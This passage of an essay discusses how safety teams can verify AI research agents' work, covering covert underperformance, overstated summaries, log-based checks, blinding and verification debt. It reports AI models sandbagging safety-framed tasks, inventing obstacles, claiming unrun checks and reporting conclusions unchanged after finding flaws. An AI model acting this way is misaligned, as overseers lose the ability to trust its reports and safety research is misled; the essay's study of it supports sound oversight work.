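An agent can also mislead a safety team by doing worse work than it is capable of without saying so. In OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when coding tasks were framed as safety research, and about 16% when matched tasks were framed as research on making models more capable. Staff had already seen the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

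The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work. OpenAI thinks refusing openly would arguably have been right for many of these tasks, since some involved teaching models to avoid oversight. The researchers would also have known from a refusal that the work hadn't been done. OpenAI didn't find the exact cause, but the gap grew during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour.

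Poor work that an agent reports as complete can make an experiment's result look worse than it should. Suppose a team asks an agent to build a detector for deceptive answers, and the agent builds a poor one without saying so. The team may conclude that detectors of this type don't work and drop a good idea. They would be especially unlikely to question the report if they had expected the detector to fail.

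### Reasons to give the reports more credit

Severe overselling is rare, and the judge detected no overselling in most of the sessions in both of Transluce's groups. A team that ignored every summary would lose a lot of accurate information. But if 1.8% of sessions had a severe case and the sessions were independent, a project of 40 sessions would have about a 52% chance of at least one. At the 0.1% rate in Transluce's own sessions, the chance would be about 4%.

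Close supervision probably helps, because an agent has fewer chances to skip something when its user reads each step. Greenblatt expects these problems to occur much less when a person works closely with the agent on ordinary software tasks, though this is a prediction rather than a measured result. The low rates in Transluce's own sessions are consistent with that prediction, but also with several other explanations.

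Newer models also do better. On Lee and colleagues' benchmark, all 15 of Claude Opus 5's papers failed the integrity check, compared with 11 of Opus 5.5's, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed on nine and GPT-6 Astra on four. Some agents also reported poor results. GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged that its method had missed one of its targets and done worse on all three materials used in a further test, then wrote its paper around those results. Lee and colleagues count this as giving up too early, but a reader would at least learn that the method had fallen short.

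The judge in that study was GPT-6 Astra, which gave its own papers the best scores. *Beyond fabrication* had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers. Claude passed 12 of them, while GPT-6 Astra had passed six, but it too found fewer problems in papers by OpenAI's agents than in those by Anthropic's. Self-preference therefore doesn't seem to explain the ranking, although the pass rate clearly depends on the judge.

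A more serious problem for safety researchers is that GPT-6 Astra, which had the best record in that study, did weaker work on safety tasks in OpenAI's study. The model had no obvious reason for ethical doubts about the physics and chemistry papers. A good record on ordinary science is therefore weak evidence that an agent will report its safety work accurately.

### Using the record in place of the summary

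A checker can treat the agent's summary as a list of claims to verify. The evidence should come from records the computer made as the code ran, such as commands, error messages and saved model responses, not from notes the agent wrote afterwards. A team can have its own software save these records where the agent can't edit them.

| Claim in the summary | What to check in the record |
|---|---|
| "All tests pass" | Which tests ran, how many the agent skipped, and whether the code changed afterwards |
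| "We ran ten seeds" | The number of finished runs, compared with the researcher's plan |
| "All 1,000 answers graded" | Why the judge stopped writing, counted for each arm |
| "Accuracy rose to 87%" | Which run, model and metric produced that number |
| "The new method beats the baseline" | Every run of both methods, including those missing from the report |

The third check exposes the bug in the deception experiment. Language model providers usually return a short code with each response that shows whether the model finished or hit its length limit. In the baseline arm, 200 of the judge's 500 comments would carry the length-limit code, compared with none in the fine-tuned arm. The record also contains the crash that led the agent to add the default grade. A researcher could find the codes and the crash without reading the pipeline.

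The list of expected runs should come from the researcher's plan, since Claude Fable 5's own list had the same gap as its experiment. The check should also cover discarded runs. *FARS* (2026) describes a fully automated system that wrote 166 papers, and calls for reviewers to compare each paper with its code, logs and raw data. Reviewers look for results that contradict the logs, and for papers that report results from a more favourable configuration than the one they describe.

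Finding a reported number in the files isn't enough to show that they support it. In *Beyond fabrication*, a simple search accepted 87 to 95% of the unsupported numbers, because most of them were in the files. The study's checking program also compares the words around the number in the paper being checked with the number's labels in the files. It then repeats the search with slightly different numbers and accepts the original only if it matches better than all of them.

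People confirmed 78 of the 85 numbers this program accepted. But it accepted only about a quarter of all the numbers, and most of the rest also had proper support, so a person should check those before the team treats any of them as an error. A language model given the same evidence accepted far more of the correct numbers, but also 19 of the 47 misplaced ones.

Logs show what the agent ran, so a reader will notice a missing comparison only if they know to expect it, and a complete log of a badly designed experiment will look orderly. When the log is too long to read, researchers should ask the agent direct questions, such as which parts of the instructions it did not complete. Greenblatt's agents usually answered these accurately, and researchers can check the answers against the log.

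### Measuring which way the errors lean

None of these studies settles whether agents overstate their success more often than they understate it, because most looked only for overstatement. Transluce's judge had no category for an agent that understated what it had done, and Lee and colleagues counted false claims of completed work but not completed work that the paper left out. High rates of overstatement could come from agents that make many errors in both directions.

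A first step would be to record whether each of the 47 misplaced numbers in *Beyond fabrication*, whose labels are public, makes the paper's result look better or worse than the correct number would. If the errors were ordinary slips, about half should make the result look better. Chance would typically move that count by about 3.4 in either direction, so 34 favourable errors would be strong evidence of a bias toward better-looking results. Some errors would not clearly make the result look better or worse, and 18 papers are a small sample.

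An experiment could separate failing to notice a problem from failing to report it. Researchers would give agents many copies of a pipeline with a planted fault that produces a warning in the log. The fault would make the result look better in half of the copies and worse in the other half. The researchers would count how often the agents' summaries mention the fault, then ask the agents directly whether they had noticed the faults they left out. If agents mentioned 80 of 100 faults that made the result look worse but only 60 of 100 that made it look better, the gap of 20 percentage points would be about three times its standard error of 6.3 points.

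The same experiment should include tasks framed as safety research and tasks framed as ordinary engineering, because GPT-6 Astra treated the two differently. It should also include human researchers working on the same pipelines, because people leave out awkward details too. Without that comparison, a team would learn how far to discount an agent's summary but not whether to trust a colleague's more.

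## How much checking each step warrants

No team has time to apply every check to every step. Reading the code, testing it, planting effects, rewriting the grader and running a reviewer model could take longer than the deception experiment itself. Some researchers therefore check lightly while they explore, and thoroughly once a published claim, a decision or further experiments depend on a result. Others object that by then researchers know which result they want, and check less carefully if they already have it.

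### Checking lightly at first

Most exploratory experiments lead nowhere, so confirming every detail of them is of little use. Researchers who favour light checking look for major mistakes, note the limitations and start the next experiment. They return to the code if they want to build on the result. *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* similarly advises collaborators to put speed well ahead of code quality, unless poor code is slowing the project down. It allows two to four weeks or more for writing a paper, partly because authors discover at that stage which experiments are missing. Researchers can also check the code thoroughly at that stage.

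BlueDot's *Why you should vibe-code your AI safety research sprint project* is more radical. It advises people with only 30 hours for a project to let agents write all the code, ask the same model for a summary, and keep questioning it until they are confident the code does what they intended. BlueDot wants participants to spend their time learning which experiments are worth running. Questioning the agent works for problems the researcher thinks to ask about. In the deception experiment, the agent would probably explain its default grade to anyone who asked about missing verdicts, but nobody has thought to ask. BlueDot also encourages participants to share their projects, so other people may rely on the results.

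Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026) give a more formal version of this position in *Managing Verification Debt*. They argue that an unchecked idea does no harm during exploration as long as everyone can see that it is provisional. It becomes "verification debt" when somebody uses it to support a later claim or decision. They propose decision gates, where a named person must either have the outstanding checks done or explicitly accept the risk. In their view, trying to verify everything would bring research to a halt.

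### Why late checks can be biased

Researchers who want more checking from the start point out that people look harder for bugs when a result disappoints them. Ferman and Finamor (2025), in *There must be an error here!*, tested a closely related idea on applicants for research jobs at the World Bank. The applicants first read about six trials in which a teaching method had raised test scores, then analysed data from an invented trial in which the method had no effect. The data used 99 to mark a missing score, as the documentation explained, and anyone who treated 99 as a real score would find a false effect. The first false effect was positive, as they expected, for a random half of the applicants and negative for the rest.

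Only 7.8% of those who would have seen the expected result caught the error. In the comparison Ferman and Finamor had planned, the figure was about 1 percentage point higher among those who would have seen the unexpected result, a difference that chance could easily explain. A more precise estimate, which also used a second question, found a difference of 1.4 points, a relative increase of 18%, with a p-value of about 0.05. They added this estimate after seeing that the design allowed it, so the evidence for the bias is modest. There was no sign that applicants with better coding skills were less prone to the bias.

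Like the deception bug, the error turns a missing value into an ordinary-looking one. More than 90% of the applicants missed it whichever result they saw, so getting people to check at all may matter more than correcting the bias. The experiment varied whether a result was expected, not whether it was welcome, and Ferman and Finamor only conjecture that researchers are similarly lax about results that support their hypotheses. They note that researchers running placebo tests expect to find nothing, so they may accept a null result caused by a bug. The same could happen with null runs.

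Late checking would miss some bugs even if researchers treated every promising result fairly. Suppose a team tries 200 ideas, of which 20 really work, and one experiment in ten has a serious bug. Suppose half of these bugs reverse the result, making a useless idea look good or a good idea look useless, and chance doesn't affect the results. Of the 180 useless ideas, 18 have buggy experiments and 9 of those look promising. Of the 20 good ideas, 2 have buggy experiments and 1 of those looks useless. The team gets 28 promising results, 19 from good ideas and 9 (32%) from bugs.

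These figures partly support waiting. If a thorough check takes an hour, the team can check its 28 promising results in 28 hours instead of spending 200 on everything. It will never check the good idea that looked useless, because nobody builds on an experiment that seems to have failed, but checking the other 172 experiments would recover one good idea at most. A five-minute look at each of the 200 experiments would take about 17 hours and might catch the more obvious bugs in both promising and disappointing results.

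### Feedback in safety research

In most fields, later research or practical use often exposes mistakes that one experiment doesn't catch. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, 2026) argues that safety research can't rely on this. The paper focuses on a developer's overall assessment, before deploying a new AI, of how likely the AI is to be secretly pursuing its own goals. If errors make that assessment too optimistic, the developer may deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the errors.

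Bowkis and colleagues also expect agents' errors to be harder to find than people's. Training rewards agents for work that human reviewers approve of, so the errors that remain tend to be ones reviewers miss. Agents may also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for, such as naming a test file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal to the model that it is being tested. And if agents design a flawed measure of safety, every later project that tries to improve on that measure inherits the flaw.

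Shared flaws make a large body of evidence look stronger than it is. Suppose ten experiments all suggest that a model is honest, and each has a 10% chance of a grading fault that would overturn its result. The chance that all ten results are wrong is one in ten billion (0.1¹⁰) if the faults are independent, but 10% if all ten experiments use the same grader.

This argument describes how research might go wrong, without measurements of how often it does. It also mainly concerns decisions about very capable AI, which few exploratory experiments directly inform. Researchers who check lightly at first can reply that they too would check everything before a deployment decision. But they may struggle to recognise when later work or decisions depend on a result, because nobody may announce it. Goodfire notes that researchers often launch several parallel experiments immediately after a successful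 first one. If the deception experiment finished in the morning, agents could be running five follow-ups by the afternoon, all based on an eight-point effect that doesn't exist.

*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026), which draws lessons from four attempts at autonomous research, recommends checking every stage, from the first ideas to the final results, so that errors don't cascade. Critic agents would do much of this checking, so it need not take much of a researcher's time, but they would share the weaknesses of reviewer models.

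### Hiding the result until the checks are done

Particle physicists have a way to make late checks less biased. In a comment on the forum post *Error detection bias in research*, a physicist describes adding an unknown random number to every result while writing the analysis code. The physicist then couldn't use how plausible a result looked to decide whether to start or stop looking for bugs. The number stayed the same from run to run, so the physicist could still see whether a change to the code had changed the result. Nobody could remove the number without a review committee's permission.

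Suppose the deception pipeline adds a hidden offset of −11 points to the gap between the two models. The team sees a gap of −3 and can't tell whether fine-tuning increased deception. If somebody then corrects the missing verdicts, the displayed gap moves from −3 to −11. The team learns that the correction moved the gap by eight points, but still doesn't know whether fine-tuning increased deception. The method is harder to use when researchers also read the answers, because they will notice how often each model deceives, though calling the models A and B helps a little.

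Hiding the result doesn't find any bugs by itself. The physicist discovered a sign error only after the thesis defence, while answering a committee member's question. A team still needs a list of checks to finish before it reveals the result, and the list should be the same whether or not the result is welcome.

### Estimating the expected loss

To decide how long the list should be, a team can estimate what an error in each step would cost on average. If *p* is the chance of an error in the step, *s* the chance that nothing later reveals it, and *C* the cost in hours if it stands, then

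expected loss = *p* × *s* × *C*.

A check that takes *c* hours and catches a share *d* of these errors is worth doing if *d* × *p* × *s* × *C* is greater than *c*.

Suppose a new grader has a 10% chance of a serious error, later steps would miss 80% of such errors, and each missed error would waste 80 hours of work. The expected loss is 0.1 × 0.8 × 80 = 6.4 hours. A one-hour check that catches 70% of these errors saves about 4.5 hours on average, for a net gain of about 3.5 hours.

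Suppose the code for a plot has a 5% chance of an error, later steps would miss only 10% of such errors, and an undetected error would waste 10 hours. The expected loss is 0.05 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.05 hours, or three minutes. Even a perfect check is worth at most that much time, so a glance is enough.

These inputs are all illustrative, and the answer depends on them. The table shows how the answer for the grader changes when one input is varied at a time.

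| Assumption about the grader | Expected loss | Saved by the one-hour check |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 6.4 hours | 4.5 hours |
| The chance of an error is 2% | 1.3 hours | 0.9 hours |
| Later steps would miss only 10% of errors | 0.8 hours | 0.6 hours |
| An undetected error would cost 8 hours | 0.6 hours | 0.4 hours |
| Five projects use the grader, so an error would cost 400 hours | 32 hours | 22 hours |

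With the other inputs unchanged, the check is expected to save more time than it takes if the chance of an error is above about 2%, or if an undetected error would waste more than about 18 hours. A team therefore doesn't need precise estimates to justify checking the grader in a project that will last for weeks. In a two-day exploration, it might settle for a ten-minute check. The plot would also need more checking if it were the only thing a decision-maker would look at. If later steps would then miss 90% of errors and a mistake would waste 80 hours, the expected loss would be 3.6 hours instead of three minutes.

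The same calculation shows when to stop checking. After the first check of the grader, an expected loss of about 1.9 hours remains. A different one-hour check that catches 70% of the remaining errors saves another 1.3 hours, so it is just worth doing. A third such check would save only 0.4 hours. If the second check tended to miss the same errors as the first and caught only 20% of what was left, it would also save only 0.4 hours, and the team should skip it.

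*AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer* (2026) recommends focusing scarce human checking on research that is uncertain, consequential and neglected. These qualities roughly match the three inputs. Uncertain work is more likely to contain errors, errors in consequential work do more harm, and errors in neglected work are less likely to be found later.

### Evidence for the inputs

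*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how often agents' research goes wrong. The researchers gave each of eight combinations of model and software 100 tasks based on published science, and let each agent work alone from the first idea to a finished report. An AI judge then examined the code, logs and reports from all 800 runs.

In 72.1% of the runs, the code differed from the method the agent described. If each run had ten equally risky, independent steps, the error rate would be about 12% per step, close to the 10% assumed for the grader. Real steps differ in risk, and many of these mismatches may not have changed a result. Galiani and colleagues found a much lower rate, about 3% per task, but their econometric tasks had clear instructions and known answers.

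Engineering faults such as crashes and numerical errors made up only 7.9% of the failures the judge recorded. Most of the others were problems with the method, reasoning or report, which wouldn't stop a run.

In 82.5% of the runs, the agent found a critical flaw while reviewing its own work, then reported its conclusion unchanged. A later step can therefore reveal an error that nobody corrects, and a team should count it as a remaining error. The judge agreed well with human experts on 50 runs, but Fei and colleagues are less confident about the group of failures that includes this one. No human supervised the runs, and a researcher who read the agent's self-review would often have seen the flaw.

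### The deception experiment, step by step

The next table applies this reasoning to the deception experiment, giving one typical silent error for each step and the smallest check that would probably catch it.

| Step | Typical silent error | Would later steps show it? | Least sufficient check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and data split | Some test questions are also in the fine-tuning data | Rarely, because the answers look normal | Count the overlap, and read five filled-in prompts per arm |
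| Fine-tuning | The code loads the original model in place of the fine-tuned one | Sometimes, if the two arms look suspiciously alike | Compare both models' answers to a few training prompts |
| Sampling | The two arms use different settings | Sometimes, if somebody reads the answers | Compare the saved settings and count the answers in each arm |
| Grading | Missing verdicts become "not deceptive" | No, because every answer has an ordinary grade | Count the judge's verdicts in each arm, and read ten random cases per arm with the full comments |
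| Statistics | Repeated answers to one question count as independent | No, the result only looks more certain | Recalculate both rates and the standard error separately |
| Plot | The labels of the two arms are swapped | Usually, because the plot disagrees with the text | Compare the plot with the table of rates |
| Write-up | The paper gives 1,000 graded answers when the judge graded 800 | No, readers will take the number as given | Trace each number and each claim of completed work to the run's records |

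Grading needs a check more than most steps because the pipeline discards information there. The judge's comments show that 200 verdicts are missing, but the statistics code receives only the grades and the plotting code receives only two rates, so nobody could find the bug from the plot alone. In general, researchers should check a step while the data still contain whatever would expose the error.

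Errors in fine-tuning are easy to mistake for a null result. If the code loads the wrong model, both arms show the same deception rate, and the team may conclude that fine-tuning has no effect and move on. Nobody is likely to return to a result like that, so the team has to check at the start that the code loads the right model, even in an exploratory project.

A mistake in one check can lead to mistakes in later ones, as the "41/41" count did in the study by Lee and colleagues. The counts in the table should therefore start from the researcher's plan.

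These checks might take an afternoon for a first experiment. In later experiments, programs can do most of the counting, so the researcher only has to read a few prompts, answers and comments. Even a team that wanted only one light check could have found the bug by reading ten random baseline cases with the judge's full comments.

### When to check more

A very good result is a reason to check again. Suppose one bug-free experiment in 200 would reach 100% accuracy, while one pipeline in ten has a bug and a tenth of these bugs produce that score. One experiment in 100 then gets a perfect score because of a bug, and about one in 200 gets it legitimately, so a perfect score raises the chance of a bug from one in ten to about two in three.

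A team that checks only surprising results, however, will miss errors that produce expected ones, such as an eight-point rise in deception after fine-tuning. A better rule is to check further whenever the team wants to act on a result, expected or not. Writing this rule down before the experiment makes the check harder to skip when the result is welcome.

A new dataset or model is another reason to recheck code, even if the code hasn't changed. *Research with AI Agents* (2026) compares reliable software to a laboratory analyser, which a lab validates against reference standards and then uses without rechecking it every time. A safety team can reuse a fixed grader in the same way, but only on answers like those it used to validate the grader. A grader that passed on short answers could fail on the baseline model's long ones. The comparison doesn't extend to the coding agent, because the agent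 gets a different task each time.

Code that other people will reuse deserves a deeper check too. As *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) points out, every later reader or user who wants to verify a piece of work has to repeat the effort. If 20 teams each spent an hour checking the same grader, that would take 20 hours in total. The original team could instead spend three hours on a better check and publish the labelled answers, the grades and a script to compare them. Each of the 20 teams might then need only ten minutes, which would bring the total, including the original team's three hours, to a little over six hours.

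Publication also warrants more checking, because a mistake can then mislead people outside the team. Before publishing, it makes sense to repeat any check the team made on an earlier version of the code.

When a team is deciding whether to deploy a model, an error could do too much harm to measure sensibly in hours of lost work. If the harm could be equivalent to 100,000 hours, even a 0.1% chance that the error remains would justify 100 hours of checking. The team will probably run out of useful checks while more checking would still be justified. It then has to state how much uncertainty remains. It should also trace which results depend on the same code, because ten experiments that share a grader provide less evidence than ten independent ones.

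### Verification debt

In *Integration and Collaboration in AI Research Work*, the economist Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham observes that AI has greatly reduced the effort of coding and analysis but has reduced the effort of verifying the results much less. Researchers used to learn how an analysis worked by writing it, but when AI writes the code, they have to build that understanding separately. Many respond by producing more results than they check.

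Goldsmith-Pinkham had Claude Code study how shares perform after companies go public. It worked for about 25 minutes and estimated that new shares trailed the market by 19.7% over three years. Its list of decisions included a robustness check that it had never run. When Goldsmith-Pinkham asked for the missing analysis, the estimate was similar, at 17.8%. Another check showed that the monthly data couldn't isolate the first day of trading, so Claude Code rebuilt the analysis with daily data, which confirmed the original result. The checks didn't change the conclusion, but nobody could have known that before running them.

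Before the agent started, Goldsmith-Pinkham asked for small, explained changes and a record of decisions so that the work would be manageable to review. This lowers *c*, the effort a check takes, so more checks are worthwhile. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes five experiments from 2023 in which people engaged more with an AI's output when verifying it took less effort, or when the consequences of a mistake were more obvious to them. A page that shows each answer beside the judge's comment and the recorded grade could therefore help more than a reminder to be careful.

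Goodfire distinguishes two kinds of "validation debt". Deep debt builds up when agents write software too complicated for people to understand, so the team needs agents for every later change. It counts unreviewed experiments as only shallow debt, because researchers can still work on related questions without them. That reasoning no longer applies once other studies reuse an experiment's code. If the deception team uses its unreviewed grading script in five more studies, for example, all five depend on that script.

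Unchecked work can build up quickly. If a team's agents finish ten experiments a day and the team can check only four, it will have 120 unchecked experiments after 20 working days. The team can start with the checks that save the most time per hour of work. The grader check saves about 4.5 hours for one hour of work, so a 15-minute check that saves two hours should come before it. Celik and Al-Hashimi suggest tracking how many items remain unchecked, how old they are, how serious an error would be and how many later results depend on them. They haven't yet tested whether keeping such a record improves research enough to justify the effort.

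Software developers already prioritize what they review in a similar way. Half of the 203 surveyed for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) required additional human review for high-risk changes, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agents' code.

### Measuring how much is enough

Better estimates of the inputs would settle much of this disagreement. Teams could start by recording, for every bug they find, which step it was in, how they found it, how long it had gone unnoticed, how many hours they lost to it, and whether it had made the result look better or worse. These logs would give realistic estimates of the time lost to bugs, but they would leave out the bugs nobody found.

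Random audits would help fill that gap. A group of teams could pick 300 finished steps at random, regardless of their results, and have experts check them thoroughly. If 10% contained a serious error, the standard error of the estimate would be about 1.7 percentage points, precise enough to tell a 10% error rate from a 3% one. The audit would measure the errors that remained after the teams' normal work.

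The experts would also miss some errors. Suppose two of them checked the same steps separately, and one found 12 errors and the other found 10, with 6 in common. The usual estimate of the total would be 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. Together they would have found 16, leaving about 4 undiscovered. The true total would be higher if both experts tended to overlook the same errors.

Bowkis and colleagues propose a more controlled test, in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team tries to find them with agents' help. If the second team also recorded how long each check took, researchers could calculate how many errors each kind of check catches per hour. Planted errors may be easier or harder to find than natural ones, so the test would work best alongside the audits.

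A trial could also compare early and late checking. Researchers would work on a set of ideas whose results the organisers already knew, perhaps from completed but unpublished projects. The organisers would randomly assign some researchers to check every step as they went, and others to check only the results they wanted to build on. They would count the false results each group accepted, the good ideas it abandoned and the hours it spent.
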